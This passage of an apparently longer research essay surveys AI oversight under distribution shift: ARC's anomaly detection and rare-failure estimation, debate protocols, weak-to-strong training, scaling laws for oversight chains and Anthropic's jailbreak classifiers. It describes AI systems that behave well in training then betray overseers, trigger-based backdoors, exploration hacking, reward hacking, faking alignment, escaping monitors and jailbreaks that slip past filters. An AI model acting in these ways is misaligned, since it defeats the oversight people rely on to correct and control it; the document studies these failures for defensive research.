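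ARC proposes a way to tell camera tampering from harmless novelty. Tampering tends to be fragile. If the system carried out only half of a tampering plan, one camera might show the diamond while another showed an empty vault. Half of an honest plan might fail to protect the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi likes the idea but gives a case where it fails. If a thief is trying to tamper with the cameras and the system is defending them, half of the honest plan would protect only half of the cameras, so the cameras would disagree.

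The opposite error, missing a real failure, may be more serious. A system that always does whatever will gain it power in the long run behaves well in training and later betrays its overseers for the same reason. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to include harmless novelty, it might include this betrayal too. Simple misgeneralisation can also go undetected. An invoice agent that always pays when the bill matches the attached document uses the same mechanism for honest goods invoices and inflated computing bills, so a detector that looks only inside the agent would find nothing unusual. Nobody has shown how to define "the usual reason" so that it includes harmless novelty but excludes these failures, though Matolcsi doesn't prove that this is impossible.

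### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Another part of ARC's programme aims to estimate in advance how often a model will fail, including failures too rare for any affordable test to reveal. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then

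$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Observing this just by running the model would take around $10^{18}$ inputs, but someone who understood the structure could estimate how often each condition holds separately, using about three million inputs in total.

Whether the three conditions are independent depends on the inputs as well as the model, so their independence may not hold after a distribution shift. If each condition stayed equally rare but all three always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would rise from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-6}$. An overseer who understood the structure could calculate the new probability without waiting for a catastrophe, but only if she knew how the inputs had changed.

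ARC's general conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is roughly that for every kind of model, some method that reasons from structure can use a suitable explanation of the model to estimate its average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. The explanation could be as long as the model itself and doesn't have to make sense to a person, provided that an algorithm can use it.

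The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) proves something like this for one simple case, a basic type of neural network with random parameters. Its method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the approximate averages, variances and correlations of the units in the first layer. It then uses these to calculate the same quantities for each later layer in turn, and never runs the network on an input. For a fixed number of layers, the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

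The advantage was larger for rare events. The method could sometimes estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as running the network on 10,000 inputs. That many random inputs would have only a 1% chance of including even one such event.

But these networks haven't learned anything. Training can create complicated patterns among the units that the method ignores, and a hidden failure would be in those patterns. ARC hopes to build an explanation alongside the model, updating it at each step of training. If this took as much computing as the training itself, it would double the total computing needed, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. ARC also plans to get around obfuscation by watching the training. It has not yet produced a method that works for trained networks in general.

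Matolcsi is sceptical of this part of the programme too, and explains why in *Low Probability Estimation*. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when a message is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary. How often these qualities coincide depends on the people who write the messages, so the model's parameters may not contain the answer. ARC replies that its estimate only needs to be as good as the model's own knowledge. That may be enough for a system that plans to wait for a particular trigger, since such a system needs some idea of when the trigger will come. It is less helpful for accidental failures, because the model may have no information about how often they occur.

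A planned trigger can also be so rare that even a perfect estimate of the risk, made in advance, would not reveal the danger. Matolcsi repeats Christiano's example of an AI system that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular published number, which was too large to factorise at the time. Any distribution that developers constructed in advance would give those factors a negligible probability, so the estimated risk would be close to zero, but somebody could later publish the factors. Checking inputs as they arrive would work better here because the overseer would see the factors, though she would still need a detector that recognised their effect on the system.

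There was also little practical evidence for the approach when Matolcsi wrote. ARC's first method did worse than importance sampling, which samples more often from inputs that are more likely to cause the failure and then corrects the estimate for this bias. The newer result for random networks addresses part of this criticism, but it doesn't show that the approach will work on models used in practice.

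By 2026, ARC had mostly paused work on mechanistic anomaly detection and was concentrating on estimation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every regular pattern in a computation has an explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every pattern they have found. That record is encouraging, although they may have noticed mainly the patterns people can explain. The second is that finding the explanation for a trained network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. Christiano gives this less than even odds, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find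 out within six to twelve months.

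## Can a weaker overseer check reasoning it could not produce itself?

Retraining an agent or catching it on a trigger helps only if someone can recognise bad behaviour. The auditor still can't tell whether 80 hours of "architecture optimisation" were worth paying for, and people can't reward good answers over bad ones if they can't tell them apart. Since 2018, researchers have partly addressed this problem by having AI systems argue against each other.

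### Following one disputed step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Both answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. For example, if Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob can suggest Bali because it is warmer. Alice can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob can reply that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of everything that could be said about both places. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

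A small calculation shows how this can work. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong:

1. Alice claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count.
2. She claims one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second count.
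3. She claims one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the second count.
4. She claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15.

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up at each step and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Two correct counts can't add up to a false total, so Bob always has something to dispute. A debate about all the numbers below $2^{100}$, more than $10^{30}$ of them, would take only 100 rounds, and the judge would still test a single number.

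Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can decide any question in PSPACE by judging a debate, provided the debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, such as who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Without debate, the judge could decide only questions that can be solved quickly or, if given a solution, those whose solutions can be checked quickly. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, two agents chose which pixels to reveal to a classifier. With six pixels per image, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

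However, the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob needs to know the true number of primes in each range, and nobody knows a practical way to count primes among numbers with hundreds of digits.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to exploit this gap, which became known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't find its factors. Alice, the dishonest debater, can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of them contains a factor.

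Bob knows that one of these claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factorise the number, and much of modern encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of picking the right range, which falls to one in 100 after Alice splits that range into ten more. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can produce the argument without any hard work. Such arguments also came up unplanned in experiments with human debaters.

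One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is for Alice to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob reads the argument and picks one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any flaw in a time roughly proportional to the argument's length, because no step leaves out a calculation. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, and the honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

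A constant number of human judgements can still be large. When judgements vary between raters, the number needed depends on how much a small change in them could affect the conclusion. If a shift of one percentage point in the judgements can change the probability of the final answer by at most one point, the published protocol needs about 20 million samples of the disputed step. The protocol was not designed to minimise this figure, which could surely be reduced.

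The more serious restriction is that the full argument must exist, and a very patient person must be able to check all of it. Alice could defend the 80 hours by listing every task, what it was for and what it saved. She couldn't do this if her judgement came from patterns in thousands of similar projects that nobody can turn into a list of reasons. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also left open what happens if the judge is wrong about some steps.

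### Giving each part a probability

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, lets Alice leave most of her argument unwritten. She still splits her claim into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. He estimates the probability that each part is true, and Alice picks a part whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low. They then debate that part in the same way, until they reach a question the judge can answer.

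Take the number with the hidden factor. Bob knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the game ended there and Alice's reward was the size of Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, or a loss of the same size if she didn't. If she picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

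$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Alice can't benefit from a flaw that she can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, without using vastly more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. But the computation he needs grows very fast with the number of parts she splits each claim into. With ten parts, the bound includes a factor of about a billion ($2^{30}$), so Alice should split each claim into only a few parts.

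The cost is that some correct arguments lose too. If a number really is prime and Alice argues for it by listing ranges without factors, Bob can express the same doubts, and the protocol can't tell her honest argument from the dishonest one. It therefore requires the honest argument to be stable. Suppose the probability of error in each part is at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

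$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A low $\rho$ means that small errors have little effect on the conclusion. If two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 50 claims to be true, $\rho$ is 50. Alice needs to find only one stable argument, and if the number is prime she can use the quick test itself. The test tries many numbers as "bases". A prime passes with every base and an odd composite number fails with at least three-quarters of them, so a few wrong results wouldn't change the verdict.

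The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above. Honest arguments that aren't stable still lose, but instability doesn't help dishonest ones, so the protocol gives up completeness to keep soundness.

### How much stability is worth

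*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with more important parts more likely to be picked, and the debate continues on that part.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most don't. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of the 66 at random exposes an error about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single error could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol rejects that argument.

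With $d$ levels of splitting, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. If $\rho$ is 4 and there are five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates would be enough to expose the claim 95% of the time. Checking everything would take $99^5$ judgements, or about 9.5 billion. Honest play is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

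Li and colleagues also prove an impossibility result. If the best argument for an answer has sensitivity $\rho$ at each of its $d$ levels, any reliable checker needs a number of human judgements at least proportional to $\rho^d$. Rearranging the argument may not reduce this number. For example, a chain of 1,024 steps that must all be correct can be split in half ten times, which lowers $\rho$ to 2, but $\rho^d$ is then $2^{10}$, which is still 1,024. The proof assumes that the checker can only ask for human judgements and can't see how people arrive at them. Stronger protocols exist for checkers that can read the code behind each judgement, but we don't have such code for human judgements.

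Research on checking a single AI system without an opponent has reached a similar result. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by other researchers that no efficient method of this kind works for every calculation that relies on black-box judgements. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to verify them all. The paper shows that efficient checking is possible if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. If that fraction is 1%, the checker needs on the order of 100 judgements. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid debate because it assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

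Requiring stability is reasonable when the evidence consists of many uncertain judgements, since nobody should trust a conclusion that fails if one of a thousand rough guesses is wrong. It is less reasonable for long chains of exact reasoning, where every step may matter, though doubly-efficient debate can handle those if Alice writes them out in full.

### Judges and debaters who learn

A winning strategy may exist without the debaters ever learning it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know how the judge decides and have to learn from the verdicts. In one example, a question has two possible answers, and Alice can support hers with a good argument or a bad one. If she uses the good argument, the judge reaches the right answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the bad one, the judge accepts whichever answer Bob supports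 in his reply.

A quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If Bob carelessly replies in her favour, the judge confirms the wrong answer, and Alice has no reason to change it. The usual training objective doesn't rule this out, because it scores Bob's strategy by its worst case. In that case Alice always has an unbeatable argument, so all his strategies look equally good. Lechner and colleagues solve this by holding Bob responsible only for rounds he could have won. But they also give an example in which opposed debaters can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. This favours cooperation only if both debaters want to find the right answer, and debate is supposed to work even when one of them doesn't.

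A judge's mistakes can cause many more mistakes by the debaters. If cooperating debaters would make at most $d$ mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, $k$ wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to $dk$. Ignoring constants, if $d$ is 20, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could cause errors 20% of the time. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, if 1% of the labels were wrong, the error rate would eventually approach 1%.

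Experiments with real judges have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that hearing a critic helped a weaker model score a stronger model's answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on a weaker AI judge's verdicts. Debate made the models less likely to exploit the judge's errors, but their accuracy levelled off below that of models trained on verified answers. The researchers think models will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict what the debaters can do. They also warn that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, whereas a human judge and a superhuman system would not.

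*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title states its finding, gives another reason for caution about AI judges. The result is encouraging for debates that people judge, but less so for large-scale training, which would probably need models to imitate human judges because people don't have time to judge every debate.

### Where distribution shift enters

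Irving and colleagues didn't design debate to solve distribution shift, and expected developers to need other methods for that. Even without a shift, training only approximates perfect play. They hoped that nearly perfect debaters would be nearly honest, but called this "far from a solid argument". They also described how training could cycle. Once both debaters are honest, they could forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, which would let one of them start lying again and win for a while.

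The theorem about prover-estimator debate shows how close to perfect play the debaters may need to be. It guarantees correct answers to more than $1-5\varepsilon$ of questions if neither side could improve its expected reward by more than about

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

where the largest reward in the final round is 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, $\rho$ at 4 and five levels, this is about 0.0000024. Alice must also have a stable argument, with parts she can answer, for all but about one question in 410,000. In return, she is right more than 95% of the time on questions from the training distribution. If one question in 1,000 later comes from an unfamiliar field where she has no such argument, the theorem's conditions no longer hold.

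The protocol by Li and colleagues is much less exposed to this problem. Bob chooses among Alice's claims by a fixed rule and doesn't have to know which are false, so his chance of exposing a false answer is the same for every question, familiar or not. If a shift leaves Alice without a good argument, she loses, and the overseer gets no useful answer rather than a wrong one. This holds as long as the judge is right about the final question and everyone has agreed on a correct rule for combining the parts. For example, a rule that treats the computing supplier's own usage reports as evidence of work done would be wrong from the start.

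But the guarantee covers only questions that are debated. Irving and colleagues suggested using debate in training and then taking the trained system's answers without one, which takes far fewer resources. The overseer then has to rely on the system's honesty carrying over from training questions to those it gets in use. If the system can recognise that nobody will challenge its answer, winning debates in training may be poor evidence that it will answer honestly.

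*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* deals with this by continuing to train the agent while it is in use. It argues that a research agent would be safe if four conditions hold: the agent has learned to debate well, debating well requires it to be mostly honest, it stays mostly honest in use, and its setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Continued retraining on debates supports the third condition. Developers would also train a separate copy of the agent to check each finished research paper, and use a paper only if it passed several debates in a row.

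Continued training also has to overcome exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use an objection that would reveal something he wants to hide. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her rewards hardly fall, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. According to the sketch, protecting reliably against exploration hacking is an unsolved problem, and nobody can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. The sketch also accepts that the third claim fails in a high-stakes setting, where developers would need direct evidence that the agent wasn't faking good behaviour.

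Honest answers may not be enough even if all four claims hold. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules, tell the truth and still pursue another aim by disclosing information in the transcript.

### Agreeing on very many objectives

Debate takes for granted that the judge knows what counts as a good answer. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree on that. There are $N$ agents and $M$ objectives, and each objective gives a value between 0 and 1 to every possible situation. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected values for each objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method needs a number of bits at least proportional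 to

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

This bound holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. For one person, one AI system, 100 objectives and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it comes to about 1,300 bits, ignoring constants, which is less than the text of this paragraph. The bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives, $M$, is astronomically large, for instance if every possible situation needs its own objective. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. That follows if human values consist of that many independent objectives, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

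The number of possible situations, $D$, may be a bigger problem. For a natural class of methods, in which agents first reconcile their beliefs and each message changes those beliefs only gradually, the minimum amount of communication also grows in proportion to $D$. Agents with limited computing power, who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, also have trouble with rare situations. If their beliefs differ by $\nu$, they may need about $1/\nu$ samples to notice. Nayebi constructs a case in which $\nu$ shrinks exponentially as $D$ grows, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially. Nayebi concludes from this that some reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what people want, is inevitable in large sets of situations.

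The construction shows that no sample of practical size covers every situation, but such a tiny difference in beliefs hardly changes the average of an objective that runs from 0 to 1. The missed situation matters if its harm is far too large for that scale, or if a distribution shift makes it common. Nayebi advises concentrating tests on the situations where failure would do the most damage, instead of aiming for even coverage. This seems right, although overseers have to identify those situations in advance.

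Nayebi also proves positive results. Ideal agents always reach agreement, after a number of messages that grows at most in proportion to

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. Cutting the number of objectives from 100 to 5 makes the second term 8,000 times smaller. Agents with limited computing power can agree too, but for just two of them and one objective, the bound on the work involved exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. That figure is an upper limit for one particular algorithm, so it doesn't show that agreement must be so expensive.

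The practical lesson is to choose a small set of objectives. In follow-up work, Nayebi proposes such a set for corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction. Deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects all take strict priority over the system's task. A coding agent may need little more than these objectives and a description of good code.

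In an online discussion of these results, one critic objected that a language model already learns a great deal about human values during pretraining, when it is first trained to predict huge amounts of text, so developers might then need to give it only a short "pointer" to what it has already learned. Nayebi replied that the bound still applies because the model has to acquire the information that makes a short pointer possible. The critic agreed but said that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, and that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about $10^{15}$ bits.

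Both are right, but the critic's point matters more in practice, because the theorem counts bits and developers already obtain most of them. The bound for one person and one system is roughly 27 bits per objective with $\varepsilon$ at 1%. At that rate, $10^{15}$ bits would be enough for tens of trillions of objectives if the text contained the right information. It probably contains much less about situations that have never occurred, and overseers would still need a way to check that the pointer had picked out the right values.

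## What do partly working schemes prove?

PQ learning, retraining and debate each work for some systems, tasks or shifts but not in general. Optimists cite the successes as evidence that oversight is possible, while pessimists cite the gaps as evidence that it isn't. How much either side has proved depends on exactly what it claims.

### What one example can refute

If the company's overseer judges every bill from the new computing supplier correctly, that refutes the claim that no overseer can ever cope with a new kind of supplier. But any number of such successes is compatible with the claim that no overseer can cope with every agent and every kind of supplier. The result also leaves open whether this overseer could cope with an agent far more capable than itself.

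| Claim | What would refute it | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme can ever work under distribution shift | One scheme that works for one system under one shift | The claim is false. PQ learning limits errors under any covariate shift for many classes of rules, if the overseer may abstain |
| No scheme works for every system and every shift | One scheme with a guarantee that covers them all | The claim is true under several precise definitions, for example if the overseer must judge every input |
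| No scheme is good enough for any useful system | One useful system whose oversight meets the standard its users need | The claim is false for some low-stakes uses, but unsettled where one mistake could do irreversible harm |
| No scheme will work for systems far more capable than their overseers | A scheme that works on such a system, or a proof whose assumptions hold for one | The claim is unsettled. Proofs about debate cover very capable debaters, but under assumptions that may fail in practice |

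A success today can still be evidence about far more capable systems. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that oversight of such systems is impossible. She also thinks that a particular scheme has an 80% chance of working on today's systems if oversight at high capability is achievable, and a 60% chance if it isn't. If the scheme works, her probability of impossibility becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 43\%.$$

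The change is small because she expected the scheme to work on today's systems either way. Ten independent successes of this kind would lower her probability that oversight at high capability is impossible to about 5%. But if all ten schemes succeed because people can still follow what today's models are doing, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. She would learn more from a harder test. If the scheme had only a 5% chance of passing when such oversight is impossible, a single pass would lower her probability from 50% to about 6%.

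### From work people can check to work they can't

Developers would like to train a model to judge work that people can check, then rely on it to judge work that people can't. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested how well such judgement carries over, using reward models, which score answers and can supply the training signal for other models. They trained a reward model on one kind of instruction, then had it pick the better of two answers to another kind. They repeated this for 69 distribution shifts.

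Many of the results looked good. After LLaMA-30B, an open language model, learned to judge answers to Python programming tasks, it picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on easy pattern puzzles, it was right about much harder ones 75% of the time.

But the researchers also built shifts in which the answer that follows the instruction lacks qualities such answers usually have. When an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, the models often chose the disobedient answer. They also chose accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. Across all the shifts, the trained LLaMA-30B was right 66% of the time on average, but it agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks whichever answer is more predictable to the original model.

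The history test was therefore less demanding than it looked. US history is very different from Python, but a model that merely favoured typical-sounding answers could also do well on the test. Similarly, the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level passed its tests because the coin was always at the end.

Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark and used it to compare seven methods of adapting a model. The best method looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good answers from bad ones. Even this method did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six of the 15 shifts. Larger models did better on shifts that were simply large, but on average they did no better on shifts designed to expose a wrong rule. The tests used LLaMA-30B, which is long out of date, so the results are a poor guide to current models. The difference between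 the two kinds of shift still matters, because a scheme can pass dozens of tests on shifts that are simply large without anyone learning which rule it follows.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

Another way to study the problem is to let a weak model play the part of the human overseer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, which was far less capable. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered,

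$$\frac{s-w}{c-w},$$

where $w$ is the teacher's accuracy, $s$ is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and $c$ is the accuracy the student reaches if it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. So a student can learn to do better than a teacher who makes many mistakes. But none of the methods worked consistently across settings, and they did particularly poorly on reward modeling, the task closest to oversight. The researchers presented the methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice.

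In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) gave the teacher unfamiliar data. The teacher had learned from ordinary photographs and had to label photographs degraded in 19 ways. The student ended up less accurate than its teacher for 11 of the 19 types of degradation.

They then developed a method that uses several weak teachers. The student starts with the examples on which all the teachers agree, then adjusts the weight it gives each teacher. It usually ended up giving the most weight to the best teacher, although it was not given information about which one that was. The method improved on the best alternative by 33% to 57%, depending on the task. It still needs at least one teacher that works adequately on the new data, and starting with the examples they agree on would reinforce any mistake that all the teachers share.

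A shift can also change what the teacher's signals mean. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a biological case study in which the labels were indirect measurements. Models learned well from these labels within one biological context, but this did not ensure good results in another, because the relationship between the labels and the inputs could change.

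In 2026, Anthropic had its own models research weak-to-strong training. Two of its researchers first spent seven days refining four earlier methods on a pair of small language models and recovered 23% of the performance gap. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The agents shared a forum and could submit attempts to a server for evaluation. But the gains vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

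It would have been wrong to conclude after the first week that 23% was close to the limit, or after the second that Claude had solved the problem. Calculating $s$, $w$ and $c$ also requires correct answers, so nobody could calculate the measure for work that no person can judge, which is the work that weak-to-strong training is meant for.

### Chains of overseers in four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap in capability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

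- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers and has to pick the right one.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program for it.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping, and a third model narrates the story and decides what happens.

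They gave each model two Elo ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Elo ratings come from chess. A player with rating $E_G$ beats one with rating $E_H$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}},$$

so a player who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then worked out how each rating changes with a model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

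They used these results to study chains, in which an overseer checks a slightly stronger system, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, but shorter steps are easier. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. Against a system 1,000 points more capable, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins only 9% of the time. In a chain of five 200-point steps, each overseer is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds with probability $0.91^5$, or about 62%. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, splitting the gap doesn't help.

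For the real games, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successful oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

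These are extrapolations from fitted lines, since nobody ran the chains. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although a failure at one step could make failure at the next more likely. The opponents misbehaved only because they were instructed to. In Backdoor Code, the more capable models won more often because they more often wrote a fault that worked. They were no better at hiding a working fault from the overseer.

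The figures are a good reason not to rely on such chains across a large gap, but they don't show that oversight across such a gap is impossible. The success rates depend on both the players and the rules of the game, and overseers can partly choose the rules. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight that favour the overseer at equal ability, and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. In Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped the overseer and made almost no difference to the opponent.

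### A filter that is useful without being perfect

Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to stop people from getting dangerous information about weapons out of its Claude models, are a partly working scheme in daily use. A jailbreak is a successful attempt to get round a model's safeguards. According to *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%.

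*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer version. A probe that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, as it did for about 5.5% of real traffic, a separate language model also examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused only 0.05% of queries.

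The researchers also tested probes and classifiers on about 7,000 conversations with attackers whose attempts they had not used in training. When they set the best probe to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, it missed about 1.4% of the attacks. This is encouraging evidence that the probe had learned more than the habits of the attackers it was trained on. The researchers then paid people to attack the full system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one method that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, and none that worked for all eight.

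One successful attack in 198,000 attempts is an excellent result, but this figure alone doesn't firmly establish that the new version is harder to beat than the previous generation of classifiers. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in that generation in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find three or four in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The attempts also weren't a random sample of future attacks. Paid attackers found no method that worked for all the questions against an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

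Other filters have done much worse in new conditions. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian in which classifiers built to detect malicious instructions to AI agents performed near chance on attacks that manipulated the context. In another 2026 study, Kale and colleagues found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being monitored.

Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, and for some models there is a proof that no efficient external filter can catch everything. A filter can still be very useful if it makes attacks rare, slow and expensive. How much protection this gives depends on the harm a single successful attack could do.

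### When rare failures add up

Großmann argues that even nearly perfect behaviour may not be good enough. An agent that goes wrong once in a million actions and takes ten million actions a day will go wrong about ten times a day. Großmann adds that one failure can affect many other systems if an agent copies itself, and that competition may favour agents whose behaviour helps them spread, even if that behaviour makes them less safe.

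The arithmetic is right, but ten failures a day could be trivial or disastrous. If each failure is a mistaken payment that costs 100 dollars, the total is 1,000 dollars a day across ten million payments, which many companies would gladly accept. If each failure instead has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, then with about 3,650 failures a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that year is about 31%. A failure rate therefore can't show that a system is safe unless we also know how bad the failures can be, and a distribution shift can change both the rate and the severity.

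Engels and colleagues make a similar calculation for chains of overseers. If people have to repeat a chain at regular intervals and each attempt has probability $p$ of permanent loss of control, the number of attempts before the chance of still being in control drops to a half is

$$\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 10%, this is between six and seven attempts, and at 1% it is about 69. Taking the risk less often can therefore help as much as making each attempt safer.

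Großmann also doubts that successes with single agents carry over to groups. Großmann cites a study by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than individual agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Moving from one agent to many is another change in conditions, and tests of individual agents don't cover it.

Großmann concludes that narrow successes don't establish a general guarantee. That is correct, but people often want less than a general guarantee from oversight. Großmann agrees that many applications don't require perfect behaviour and that some narrow problems are solvable under restricted conditions. The argument is strongest for systems that many people use for almost anything and that could do serious harm, because their overseers can't restrict the conditions or the stakes.

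### When the evidence is hard to check

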